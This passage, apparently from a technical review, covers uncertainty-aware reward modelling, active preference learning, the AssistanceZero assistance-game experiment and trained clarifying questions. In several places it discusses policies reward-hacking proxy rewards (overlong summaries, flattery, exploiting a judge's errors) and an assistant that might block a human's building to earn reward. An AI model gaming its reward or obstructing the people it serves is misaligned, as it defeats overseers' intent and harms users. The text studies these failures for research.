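of the best reward, where ρ is the standard deviation of the learned reward's error divided by that of the true reward. If the two are equal, the fraction is 71%.

The theorem doesn't explain the decline in the experiments, because under ordinary best-of-n the error slows the rise of the true reward but never reverses it, as with independent, normally distributed noise. The theorem also concerns random targets, which did poorly in the experiments. Its assumptions exclude bad responses that look familiar and good ones that look new, the two cases where distance should mislead.

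### Shared errors that distance can miss

In the earlier summary example, five reward models agreed that ten extra words were worth about 0.20 points. Suppose one feature in AdvPO's embedding records length, in tens of words above or below the average, and 10,000 training summaries each lie half a unit (five words) from the average. The entry for length in M is then about 2,500, so ten extra words have an uncertainty of b/50. With b = 3, which is within the range Zhang and colleagues tried, the uncertainty is 0.06 points.

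A policy that makes every summary 300 words too long gains 6.0 points of reward and loses only 1.8 to the penalty. Like the ensemble's disagreement, the penalty grows with distance but stays smaller than the reward. Caution squares its error, so its penalty could eventually exceed the reward if the prediction error keeps growing with length.

The lists in the Google study would be harder to detect. About 8% of the replies in the comparisons were lists, so each dialogue reward model had trained on roughly 3,500 of them. If a single feature marked lists, AdvPO with b = 3 would penalize a policy that raised their share from 8% to 50% by about 0.02 points. A per-response measure would probably do no better, because no single list is unusual.

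Caution also treats the policy's ordinary responses as safe. If the policy already tends to flatter people, flattery will look familiar, whatever raters think of it. Limiting how far training can move the policy has a similar weakness. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) reports a proof that many divergence-based methods still allow reward hacking when they learn from a fixed dataset.

Neither team tested its method on an error that every member of an ensemble was known to share. Yu and colleagues saw accuracy decline at large n with three reward models from two developers, which suggests a common weakness. But in their main results they applied caution to only one of the three, and they don't report whether all three favored the same wrong answers. They also didn't compare caution with an ensemble.

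### The cost in useful novelty

A distance measure can also reject a good response because it is new. Neither paper measured how often this happens. On GSM8K, caution raised the best accuracy, so any harm from such rejections was smaller than the benefit. But each GSM8K problem has one correct answer, and an unusual solution scores no higher than a familiar one. The harm could be much greater in creative writing or research, where the best response may be unlike anything in the training data.

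Zhang and colleagues tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that here based its uncertainty on distances between embeddings. In the summary task, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500 of training, while the proxy and gold scores still agreed. They preferred AdvPO's measure mainly because it didn't produce this false alarm.

A response's distance from the training data doesn't show whether it is a new exploit or a new idea, but a person who reads the response can often tell. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their uncertainty estimates to choose data for further training, though they used the estimates only to penalize the policy.

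## Using uncertainty to choose which comparisons people judge

An uncertainty penalty steers the policy away from responses that the reward model can't score reliably. A developer can also have people judge those responses, which Zhang and colleagues suggested but did not try. Researchers call this active preference learning. The developer uses the reward model to choose which pairs of responses people compare, instead of picking pairs at random. In some experiments this reduced the number of comparisons needed by a factor of ten, but in others it did no better than random choice.

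### The query ensemble of 2017

Using uncertainty to choose comparisons dates back to the start of deep learning from human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's judgments of video clips. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. They could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them, and the system discarded pairs they couldn't compare.

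The system used an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see. Each reward model predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and the system showed people the pairs on which these predictions varied most.

Suppose the three reward models give probabilities of 50%, 50% and 50% for pair X, and 10%, 50% and 90% for pair Y. The models disagree only about Y, where the variance is about 0.11 instead of zero. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this difference, because the average is 50% for both pairs. An answer about Y would be evidence against at least one of the models, while another answer about X would change them little because all three already predict that people will split evenly.

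Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with random choice, using answers computed from the true reward instead of human answers. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the results worse. They called the rule a crude approximation and said that a system should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information. The dissertation *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* tested explanations for these mixed results and found that the benefit over random choice depends on two properties that vary strongly with the environment and task.

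The evidence was clearer that people should keep comparing behavior throughout training. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and policies exploited what it missed. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley could go on forever. When the team kept asking for comparisons, people could judge the behavior the policy had developed.

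### No benefit from a fixed pool of summaries

Comparing long texts takes much longer than comparing short clips. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that one person working full-time would need more than four years to make 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each. They tested whether active selection could reduce the number of comparisons needed.

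They started with 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already compared, and hid the answers. Their procedure drew 16 pairs at random, used a 417-million-parameter reward model to choose one of them, and revealed the human answer. It repeated this until it had 4,096 answers. They tried three rules for choosing a pair:

- **Least confidence.** Choose the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
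- **Highest variance.** Choose the pair on which the members of an ensemble disagree most, as in the 2017 system.
- **Thompson sampling.** Pick one member of the ensemble at random and choose the item to which it gives the highest predicted reward.

No rule produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. Gleave and Irving attributed the least-confidence rule's failure to its tendency to select pairs on which people differ. The two ensemble rules were supposed to avoid this problem, so Gleave and Irving checked whether the ensemble's disagreement was informative.

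For this test they trained a reward model on all the human answers and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on answers sampled from that model, and measured the rank correlation between each ensemble's disagreement about a pair and its error on that pair. This correlation is one if pairs with more disagreement always have larger errors, and zero if there is no such tendency. It was about 0.25 with three members and highest with 42, at 0.36, which means that even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

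Gleave and Irving suspected the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained network. The members differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and in which half of the comparisons they learned from. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the network already learned, but this also keeps the members similar. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several networks, and Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models with different pretraining disagree more.

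### Choosing between fresh responses

Two years later, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported a large benefit. Its reward model consisted of ten small networks, or heads, on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model whose weights stayed frozen. The rater was simulated by a second reward model, which was built on the much larger Gemini Pro, trained on human comparisons, and gave answers that followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

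For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the system had to choose two of them for the rater to compare. The team tested two rules that use the heads' disagreement. Infomax works as follows:

1. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs, use the heads to predict the probability that a rater would prefer one response to the other.
2. Calculate how much this probability varies between heads.
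3. Send the rater the pair with the highest variance.

Double Thompson sampling looks for responses that might be the best of the 100:

1. Pick a head at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Pick a head at random again and take the response that this head scores highest.
3. If both heads chose the same response, repeat step 2 up to 30 times. If no other response turns up, take one at random.
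4. Send the two responses to the rater.

Suppose there are only three heads and four responses, with these scores:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Response B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Response C | −1.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Response D | −4.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The heads' predicted probabilities that a rater would prefer C to D are 95%, 5% and 50%, while those for A over B are 62%, 38% and 62%. Infomax selects C and D for comparison because the heads' predictions differ more for that pair. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B because each is the response that some head scores highest. Comparing A and B could change which response the system selects. Comparing C and D would resolve a larger disagreement, but every head already scores both far below A and B.

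Dwaracherla and colleagues measured performance by having the trained reward model choose the best of 100 new responses, which the simulated rater then compared with a single response from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the level that choosing pairs at random reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues think this is probably because it kept choosing pairs that were informative about rewards, whether or not the information helped to identify the best responses.

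They also tried a rule that favored high-scoring responses but used a single reward model with no measure of uncertainty. It did worse than double Thompson sampling, so favoring high-scoring responses was not enough. For one test prompt, both systems at some point predicted that raters would prefer the worse of two responses. The predictions of the heads in the double Thompson system still showed uncertainty, and that system later corrected the error, but the single reward model never did.

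Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, had made the same point about robots. In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know, and has time for only four moves. Two routes could plausibly be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's opinion of cherries and pears can't affect the choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

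Their method first finds the two plausibly optimal policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then asks the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about

G(π₁) − G(π₂)

where G is a policy's expected total reward. As in the off-switch game, the answer is valuable because it can change what the robot does.

### Why the results differed

Shared pretraining can't fully explain why Gleave and Irving found no benefit. The ten heads in the Gemini experiment were useful although they shared a frozen network, which left them even less room to differ than ensemble members whose layers can all change. It may have helped that training penalized each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, which kept the heads from becoming too similar.

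The selection rule isn't a full explanation either, because infomax is essentially the highest-variance rule that Gleave and Irving tried, and it worked well early in the Gemini experiment. Their 4,096 answers would be about the first tenth of a run of 40,000.

The pools of candidate pairs differed much more. Gleave and Irving's rules could pick one of 16 existing pairs, while infomax could pick one of 4,950 new ones. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that a fixed pool may understate the benefit of active selection, because new summaries could form more informative pairs.

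The two teams also measured success differently. Gleave and Irving tested their reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, many of which may compare two mediocre summaries. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested how well their reward model picked the best of 100 responses, which favors a rule for choosing comparisons that concentrates on the top candidates.

The simulated rater may have helped too. Its answers came from a reward function and followed the formula that the heads assumed, whereas people's choices may not fit any single reward function. Noise in the answers is a less likely explanation, because the simulated rater gave the same answer to a repeated pair only about 62% of the time on average.

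Fresh responses and simulated raters don't guarantee that active selection helps. The later paper *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used both to train policies of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization. Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random choice, whether the rater was a small reward model or a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and it made each round of asking and updating take about 20 times as long.

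Their selection rule, however, chose the prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It did not use disagreement between reward models. A policy may give unpredictable responses to a prompt because many different answers are good, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this rule than against choosing questions by epistemic uncertainty.

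Active selection didn't reliably prevent overoptimization in these experiments. With the weakest judge, policies often beat their starting model in more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Selection seemed to stabilize the fragile 2-billion-parameter Gemma, though stronger models benefited much less. With a safety-trained judge, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average under random selection, because some runs collapsed, but barely changed under active selection.

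### What makes a comparison useful

Recent studies disagree about whether raters should compare responses of similar or very different quality. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, chose pairs by Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation is expected to reveal about a model's parameters. For the last layer of a reward model, the information from one comparison is

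p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

Each comparison adds this term to the curvature matrix in the Laplace approximation. A large difference in features, d, helps because it tests more of the feature space, but p(1 − p) shrinks if that difference also makes the answer predictable. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend pairs that explore the feature space but have only moderate differences in reward. They report that their method did well against other selection rules on several models and datasets.

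Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead looked for pairs of responses that differed greatly in quality. They collected responses from 30 language models and had another language model judge the selected pairs. One of their new rules, double reversed Thompson sampling, pairs the response that one randomly sampled reward function scores highest with the response that another sampled function scores lowest. Policies and reward models trained on the resulting data did at least as well as those trained on data chosen by fixed rules, with as little as a sixth of the labels.

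In the example with four responses, this rule would pair A or B with C or D. Every head already gives the better response at least a 97% chance of winning, so the expected answer would barely change the reward model. But Melikidze and colleagues also used the pairs to train policies directly, and a clear contrast between a good and a bad response can help train a policy even when the answer is predictable.

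Such pairs could also expose an error that all the heads share. If they all overrate long summaries, the highest-scoring summary will tend to be long and the lowest-scoring one short, and a rater who prefers the short one will contradict every head. Infomax would skip this pair because the heads agree about it. Double Thompson sampling would tend to pair two long summaries, so the rater's choice would provide little evidence about whether the heads overrate length.

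Other recent results favor active selection. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over earlier methods in reward model accuracy and best-of-n selection. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, extended the Gemini work to Google's Gemma models. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their system matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. They extrapolate that their system with a million labels would match ordinary RLHF with a billion.

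The tenfold saving doesn't isolate the effect of choosing better questions. The system also updated the policy and the reward model as answers arrived, whereas the RLHF baseline learned from a fixed dataset. Christiano and colleagues had already found that continuing to collect comparisons during training makes a large difference. The size of the saving also depends on how slowly ordinary RLHF improves with more labels. If its performance barely rises between 20,000 and 200,000 labels, even a small improvement in quality will look like a tenfold saving in data.

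### Asking real people

Many of these experiments used models as raters because newly generated responses have no human labels. To avoid paying annotators at every round, *ActiveDPO (2025)* labeled these responses with a reward model trained on human comparisons. It also argues that human labels usually cost far more than the computation needed to choose which pairs to label, which is a reason to accept slower selection. Simulated raters don't reproduce the errors people make when they are tired or misunderstand a question, so these experiments can't show whether the chosen pairs are unusually hard for people to judge.

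In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied real people's answers with a simulated robot arm. A person first shows the robot how to carry a cup of coffee, but may pay little attention to some features of the task, such as the distance to a bystander. An earlier method from the same team detects these neglected features from the demonstrations, and the new method uses the result to set the robot's prior. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, treats the weights of neglected features as unknown, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero.

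The robot then chooses questions by expected information gain, the measure that He and Dragan used to choose driving situations. It mostly asks about the neglected features because the prior is widest for those. It also tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on these when comparing two movements.

In simulation, the new prior led to 13.0% better performance than standard active learning after five questions, on average, and 11.3% better after ten, with a largest advantage of 30.8%. With explanations, however, simulated performance rose over the first few questions and then declined when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. If people attend only to the neglected feature, their answers don't show how to balance it against the others.

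Merker and colleagues then tested the method with 12 participants, who answered ten questions for each task. The new prior and the explanations each significantly improved the reward the robot learned, and using both worked better than using either alone. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But participants did not significantly prefer questions with explanations, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

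The study supports asking targeted questions, but it tested them under favorable conditions. The researchers gave the robot a correct list of the neglected features, so it could not misidentify them. They also told participants what the robot should achieve, so the participants' answers didn't express their own preferences. All four versions chose their questions actively, so the study doesn't show how much answers to random questions would have helped.

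### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A developer can also send uncertain comparisons to a better but slower model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two responses directly. When its uncertainty was high, they sent the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before it answers.

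The uncertainty measure was

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

where φ lists the features of the pair, Σ is the covariance matrix of the output weights, and λ sets the scale. The term φᵀΣφ is the variance from the Laplace approximation, computed here for a pair instead of a single response. This avoids the arbitrary zero point of ordinary rewards. The measure reflects only epistemic uncertainty, because a stronger judge can't do much about pairs over which people differ.

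Xu and colleagues compared this method with sending the same number of pairs at random. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
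| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On both benchmarks, the judge corrected more errors when it received the uncertain pairs. But the method can't correct errors on pairs where the smaller model is confident. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the better style, sending the uncertain pairs raised accuracy from 44.9% to 65.3%. Accuracy was 78.9% when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair, so the pairs that weren't sent still contained many errors.

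The benefit was smaller when the team used the combined judgments to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the judge received the most uncertain 18% of pairs. Sending the judge a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%. Sending it about 6% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, which is worse than not using the judge, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

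*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, from Google DeepMind, proposes a similar arrangement for supervising AI systems, in which an AI judge weaker than the system it oversees would seek further guidance when it is unsure. The judge's uncertainty must be well calibrated against the most reliable oversight available, but according to the document, language models report their own uncertainty unreliably.

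Xu and colleagues suggest that people could replace the stronger judge for the most uncertain pairs. The human judgments could also help retrain the reward model, which the DeepSeek verdicts did not do in this experiment.

### Who asks the questions

Christiano and colleagues describe their system as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can act only by stating preferences. It is closer to that game than ordinary RLHF is, because people's answers affect which questions come next. But a separate program chooses the questions, as in He and Dragan's driving system. The policy cannot ask questions and only maximizes the average reward that the ensemble predicts.

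The same is true of the later language model systems. Dwaracherla and colleagues looked for responses that are good in isolation and left multi-turn conversations to future research. Even the robot in the MIT study, which tells people what it is unsure about, asks a fixed number of questions before it acts, so it never has to decide whether another question is worth a person's time.

If 60% of raters prefer the hotel near the beach to the one near the station in the earlier example, active selection might establish this with very few comparisons. The reward models would then agree, and the program would move on to other questions. But only the user can say which hotel they want, and a policy trained on the raters' answers may book the beach hotel for everyone, including a traveler who needs to be near the station for an early train.

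## Assistants that act on uncertainty about the goal: AssistanceZero

An assistant that books hotels for many travelers has to act while uncertain about what each one wants. It can learn to do this by playing assistance games, in which the goal changes from one game to the next and only the human can see it. Researchers had solved such games only in small settings with fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

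### Building a house without seeing the plan

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The world is a grid of 1,100 cells, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. The human sees the target house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the grid and what the human does. The players can't send each other messages. They share a score, which rises by one point for each block either player places or breaks correctly and falls by one point for each mistake.

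If a block has probability p of being right, placing it earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. At the start of training, the assistant has not yet learned anything about houses, so nearly every block it places is wrong.

PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but failed when it couldn't. The clearest pattern in the early rewards was that building lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The rewards were also noisy, because they depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's. PPO had to learn both what the human was building and how to help from this signal alone.

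Laidlaw and colleagues tried several fixes. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then earn more reward by keeping the human from building.

### Separating prediction from planning

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search requires knowing what each move leads to and what it is worth. In an assistance game, both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero learns to predict them. Its neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

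- the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house
- the probability of each action that the human might take next
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- a set of promising actions for the assistant

To choose an action, the program runs many simulations of how the game might continue:

1. It picks an assistant action, favoring those that the network suggests or that did well in earlier simulations.
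2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It scores the two actions by averaging their reward over the possible houses.
4. It adds both actions to the imagined history and runs the network again, which revises the predicted house.
5. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that it has not explored, where it uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward.

The fourth step can make waiting worthwhile, because the human's next action will reveal something about the house. The search can find that placing a block after seeing that action is worth more than placing it now.

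No computer could list all 10^400 possible houses, so the network predicts 11,000 probabilities, ten for each cell. These are enough to score an action because each block adds or subtracts its point separately.

During training, the program that runs the games has the blueprint and uses it afterwards to correct the network's predictions. The assistant therefore learns about houses from every game, even one in which all its actions were bad, whereas PPO learned only from the score.

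The table shows the results on 1,000 houses that were not in the training data, with a simulated human as the partner.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so by then the network's suggested actions were as good as the search's choices. Removing the network's memory of earlier steps reduced the assistant's contribution to about zero, because its help depended on evidence it had gathered during the game.

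### Modeling the human

The assistant can learn from the human's actions only if its model of how people act is reasonably accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight simulated humans with them. After three minutes, the people had completed 25% of a house on average. Simulated humans trained purely to maximize reward had completed about 80%, and one that only imitated the recordings had completed 9%. The most realistic one, which searched for good actions but stayed close to what the imitator would do, had completed 26%.

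Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing humans generally did worst with other partners. An assistant used to a builder who makes no mistakes may interpret a person's mistake as part of the plan.

### Comparison with other training methods

The team compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training imitated stages of language model training. For the first, the pretrained assistant, they trained a network that could not see the blueprint to predict a simulated human's actions, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. For the second, they fine-tuned this network on recordings of an expert human assistant, much as developers fine-tune language models on human demonstrations before RLHF.

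The most realistic simulated human needed 245 actions when building alone. The pretrained and fine-tuned assistants each saved about five of those actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65 and built 26% of the house.

The experiment doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because it had no RLHF baseline. One reason for leaving it out is that RLHF would require comparing single actions. More than half of these are movements, and it is hard to judge whether stepping left helps more than stepping up. The fine-tuned baseline was weak, since it had only nine recorded games to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practice with a simulated partner.

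Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three partners, in varying order and without knowing which partner they had. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

Participants were most impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. Nobody had programmed a rule for this. The assistant treated the broken block as evidence about the height of the walls, so it also changed its expectations for the neighboring blocks. In another game, the human outlined a foundation and the assistant then dug it out.

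The corrections are better evidence that the assistant acted on a belief about the goal than the waiting is, because the pretrained baseline, which acted only on confident predictions, also waited when it was unsure. The study did not measure whether AssistanceZero ever acted to learn something. It also could not test whether the assistant would ask a question or accept being switched off, since the game allowed neither.

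### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a language model in the same way:

1. Collect a large set of written task descriptions, and draw one as the hidden goal of each conversation.
2. Prompt a language model to play a human who has that task, perhaps after fine-tuning it on real chats.
3. Let the assistant and the simulated human exchange messages until the human ends the conversation.
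4. Have another language model, which can read the task description, judge whether the assistant completed the task. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace this judge.

Because the reward comes at the end, asking a question is worthwhile if it leads to a better result. Deceiving the simulated human gains the assistant little, because the judge is given the real task. But the judge scores imperfectly, and a policy trained hard against it could exploit its errors. The Minecraft assistant could not do this because its reward was an exact count of blocks.

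Several teams have used parts of this recipe. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation would continue after each response and rewards responses that lead towards the user's goal. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning on conversations with a simulated shopper, without telling it what the shopper intended to buy. They rewarded the model for identifying the product, not for completing a task. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the theory to goals that nobody listed in advance. None of these projects used the whole recipe to replace RLHF in a general-purpose assistant.

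### Why a penalty doesn't make the policy uncertain

Penalizing uncertain rewards doesn't give the policy the belief it needs in order to defer. The argument has five steps:

1. For each response, the reward model produces a range of plausible rewards.
2. The penalty reduces that range to one number. This is true of every cautious rule, including the effective-reward formula that unifies them.
3. Training changes the policy to raise the average of these numbers, minus the KL penalty. The policy would come out the same if the developers had been certain of the numbers from the start.
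4. The policy therefore never needs to keep several possible goals in mind. In ordinary use it runs without the reward model, so it has no access to the original range either.
5. To learn from an objection, an assistant needs a belief about what the user wants and an idea of how likely the objection would be under each possibility. The penalty provides neither.

Suppose an assistant believes there is a 60% chance that a traveler wants the beach hotel and a 40% chance that they want the one near the station. It books the beach hotel, and the traveler objects. If travelers object to the wrong hotel 90% of the time and to the right one 5% of the time, the probability that this traveler wanted the beach falls to

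0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 8%

and the assistant switches to the station hotel.

A policy trained on penalized scores may also switch, because the objection is in its prompt and raters probably like replies that fix a mistake. But the policy would have learned this from the ratings, and could have learned it just as well without the penalty. The reward model's uncertainty is about raters in general, so nothing this traveler writes will reduce it.

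Ordinary training doesn't seem to teach models to identify the different things a user might mean. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that neither sampling many responses to an ambiguous request nor changing the prompt format recovered its possible meanings, and that only training the model to list the interpretations did.

### Can a policy learn to ask anyway?

Developers can train a policy to ask questions by rewarding them, even if the policy has no belief about the user's goal. In ordinary RLHF, raters judge a question before anyone has answered it, so the question may look less useful than a guess. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes preference labels that also account for the exchange that follows. Models trained on these labels did better than models trained on ordinary ones, and could learn when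 a question was worth asking. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports similar success from directly rewarding a model for asking the right question at the right time. The trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the original model's, and its conversations were shorter.

The objection is right that training can teach a policy to ask questions. But the developers got these results without an uncertainty penalty, by changing the reward so that a question could earn credit for the information it brought in.

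It is less clear how well such training works. Dai and colleagues gave 14 language models a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and let them question a simulated user. When a model stopped asking, it had to pick the user's real task from 15 candidates. On average, the models picked correctly 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in programming. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and some stopped asking after one or two turns.

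People in the same role succeeded 48% of the time in a smaller shopping test with more detailed requests, compared with about 25% for the typical model and 37% for the best. There were only 50 human sessions, so the lead over the best model could be chance. When the models read the people's conversations instead of holding their own, the typical model's success rate rose to about 50%, so the models could interpret answers well enough but had asked the wrong questions in their own conversations.

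The team then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the shopping task, first by imitation and then, separately, by reinforcement learning. They measured its confidence by having it score the candidates after each turn.

| When the model stopped asking, it was | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 11.0% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Right but unsure | 4.0% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
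| Wrong but unsure | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |
| Wrong and confident | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |

Reinforcement learning made confident mistakes much rarer, but the model was still wrong about three times in four. It was less confident after training, and its conversations reduced its uncertainty only about half as much as before. It usually chose a product while still uncertain, whereas an assistant that defers would have kept asking questions or left the choice to the user.

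*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the main bottleneck in question answering is instead using the user's reply after the model has asked. The tasks differ, so both findings may be correct. A model that asks good questions may still fail to use the answers to produce a better result.

Results on ambiguous requests can also mislead, because a model that always asks clarifying questions will do very well on them even if it can't tell when a question is needed. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) therefore reports separately how often its trained model questions users whose requests were already clear.

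### Asking when the answer is worth it

A more demanding test is whether an assistant changes how much it asks when the value of asking changes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that passes this test without any extra training. It uses an ordinary language model to carry out the calculation from the off-switch game in conversation:

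1. The language model proposes several things the user might want and weighs how well each fits the conversation.
2. It imagines asking a question, simulates the user's possible answers, and estimates how good its action would be after each one.
3. It asks only if the expected result, minus the cost of the question to the user, is better than that of acting now.

Suppose booking the right hotel earns 10 points, booking the wrong one loses 8, and asking a question loses 1. If the booking is final, booking the beach hotel immediately earns 2.8 points on average, the same as acting at once in the off-switch example, while asking first earns 9. If the user can instead cancel a wrong booking without losing points, and correcting the assistant loses 1 point, the assistant should book the beach hotel immediately. This earns 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 9.6 points on average, because only 40% of users will need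 to correct it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observed this shift in an experiment on ambiguous questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. That total rose for every other method in this comparison, including a model fine-tuned to ask questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions, and even fewer when given more time to reason.

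On a second benchmark, the assistant had to cook for users with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not seen. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

These results support keeping an explicit belief about the user's intent, but REVOIR looks only one question ahead and was tested only with simulated users. In the question-answering test, it considered only five possible intents at a time. If the user's real intent is missing and the candidates all favor the same action, REVOIR will not ask, just as Carey's robot ignored its instructions.

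Some researchers want assistants to leave decisions to people without modeling their goals. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to increase the human's ability to make the changes they want. It raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. This training gives the assistant a reason to leave important decisions to the human that doesn't depend on uncertainty about a reward.

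### What training leaves in the policy

REVOIR computes its belief outside the language model's weights. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can put a usable belief inside the model, using a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to work out how much the user cares about each.

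The team compared two fine-tuned versions of the same 9-billion-parameter model. One was trained to give the user's true choice in every round, and the other to copy an ideal Bayesian program, which tracks the probability of every possible set of tastes and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. This program is sometimes wrong about the user, especially early on, but its recommendations always follow from the evidence so far. The true choice may depend on tastes that the user hasn't yet revealed.

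On new users, the model trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with that program 84% of the time, and the model trained on true choices agreed 69% of the time. The team then looked for beliefs inside the models:

- **Whether the models hold beliefs.** The team could read estimates of the user's tastes from both models' internal activity. Those of the Bayesian-trained model were closer to the correct posterior.
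- **Whether they use them.** The team altered this activity to insert a different belief, such as a liking for cheap flights. The Bayesian-trained model changed its recommendation when it should, and kept it when it should, 77% of the time. The other model managed 52%, close to chance.
- **How well they use them.** The team fed each model's beliefs into an exact calculation of the best flight. This raised the Bayesian-trained model's agreement by only 2 points but the other model's by 9, so the second model held information that it wasn't using.

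Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian-trained model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. The model's beliefs were imperfect, and it relied on them only partly.

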